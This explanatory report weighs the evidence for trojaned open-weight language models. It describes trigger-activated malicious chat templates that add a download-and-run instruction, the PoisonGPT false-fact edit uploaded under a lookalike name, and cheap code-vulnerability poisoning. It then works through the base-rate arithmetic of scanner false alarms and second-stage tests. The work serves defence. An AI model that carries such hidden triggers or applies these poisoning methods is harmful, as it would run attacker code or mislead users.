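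In these models, the attackers had altered the chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, one attacker's template secretly added an instruction to download and run a script. To someone who only sends prompts, this would look exactly like a trojan with a trigger. However, the instructions are readable text, and replacing the template removes them without changing any weights. The other attacker also hid a program after the end of the model's data, in a place that is never read by software that runs the model.

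Düzgün's scan, which comes from a single researcher's report, searched for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it could not have found a trojan in the weights.

### No confirmed attack through trojaned weights

There is apparently no publicly confirmed case of a real attack using a trojan in the weights of a deployed or shared model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE writes that trojaned models have already appeared "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration.

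In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. This is weak evidence of stealth, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language and a false claim about the moon landing would hardly affect the score.

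PoisonGPT's creators announced what they had done, so nobody had to detect it. Hugging Face then disabled the repository. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Huynh calls PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact".

Other reports also concern experiments. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says that security researchers have no record of the attack it describes in deployed systems, but this covers only one laboratory method, not trojans in general. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had trained a model to write code with a serious security flaw. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100.

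At that price, cost probably isn't what has stopped attackers. They may prefer malicious files, which can take over a computer directly, whereas a trojan in the weights works only if someone sends the trigger and acts on the output. There may also be trojans that nobody has noticed, since a victim who sees one bad answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

The absence of known cases would be more informative if somebody had searched systematically. If one shared model in 10,000 were trojaned, a researcher with a perfect detector would have to test about 30,000 randomly chosen models for a 95% chance of finding at least one. No detector is perfect, and the experiments on language models have usually involved a few dozen models at most.

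Without confirmed cases of real trojans, nobody can compare how often people discover them by noticing odd behavior with how often they do so by examining weights. All the evidence on this question comes from trojans that researchers planted.

### Why most alarms would be false

A search of public models would also produce many false alarms, because clean models presumably far outnumber trojaned ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 shared models are trojaned, and that a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would raise

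100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real. An investigator would have to examine about 112 flagged models for each trojan found.

Small tests can't establish that a scanner is accurate enough to search large numbers of models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that combines weight differences, a search for triggers, internal values and outputs. It labelled four of five trojaned models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the scanner flagged every model. If only "backdoored" counts, it raised no false alarms, but a scanner that wrongly flags 16% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 17. At that 16% rate, scanning a million clean models would produce about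 160,000 false alarms.

A second test can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 80% of the trojaned models that the scanner flagged and only one in 1,000 of the clean ones. This leaves 72 trojaned models and about 10 clean ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms are real. The second test can be much slower because it examines only the 10,089 flagged models. At an hour each, one computer would finish in about 14 months, compared with 114 years for the full million.

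When a model fails a test of its weights, a good second test is to find an input that makes it do something harmful that it does not do otherwise. Other people can repeat the result, and the model's owner learns what the danger is. Another statistic of the weights would be a poor second test because a clean model with unusual weights might fail both.

Kruger's mistake shows that the demonstration needs the right controls, including running the same input on related models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 2 repeatedly gave an oddly formatted answer to a specially wrapped request for a haiku about spring, but not to one about autumn. This looked like a trigger until model 1 responded to the spring request the same way. Even this control may not rule out a natural trojan in a clean model.

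Failing to demonstrate a trojan does not prove that a model is clean. In the example, the scanner misses 10 of the 100 trojaned models and another 18 are dismissed after the second test, so 28 remain in circulation. Reese and colleagues advise organizations not to rely on any single safeguard, and to combine checks on a model's origin with filtering and continuous monitoring once the model is in use.
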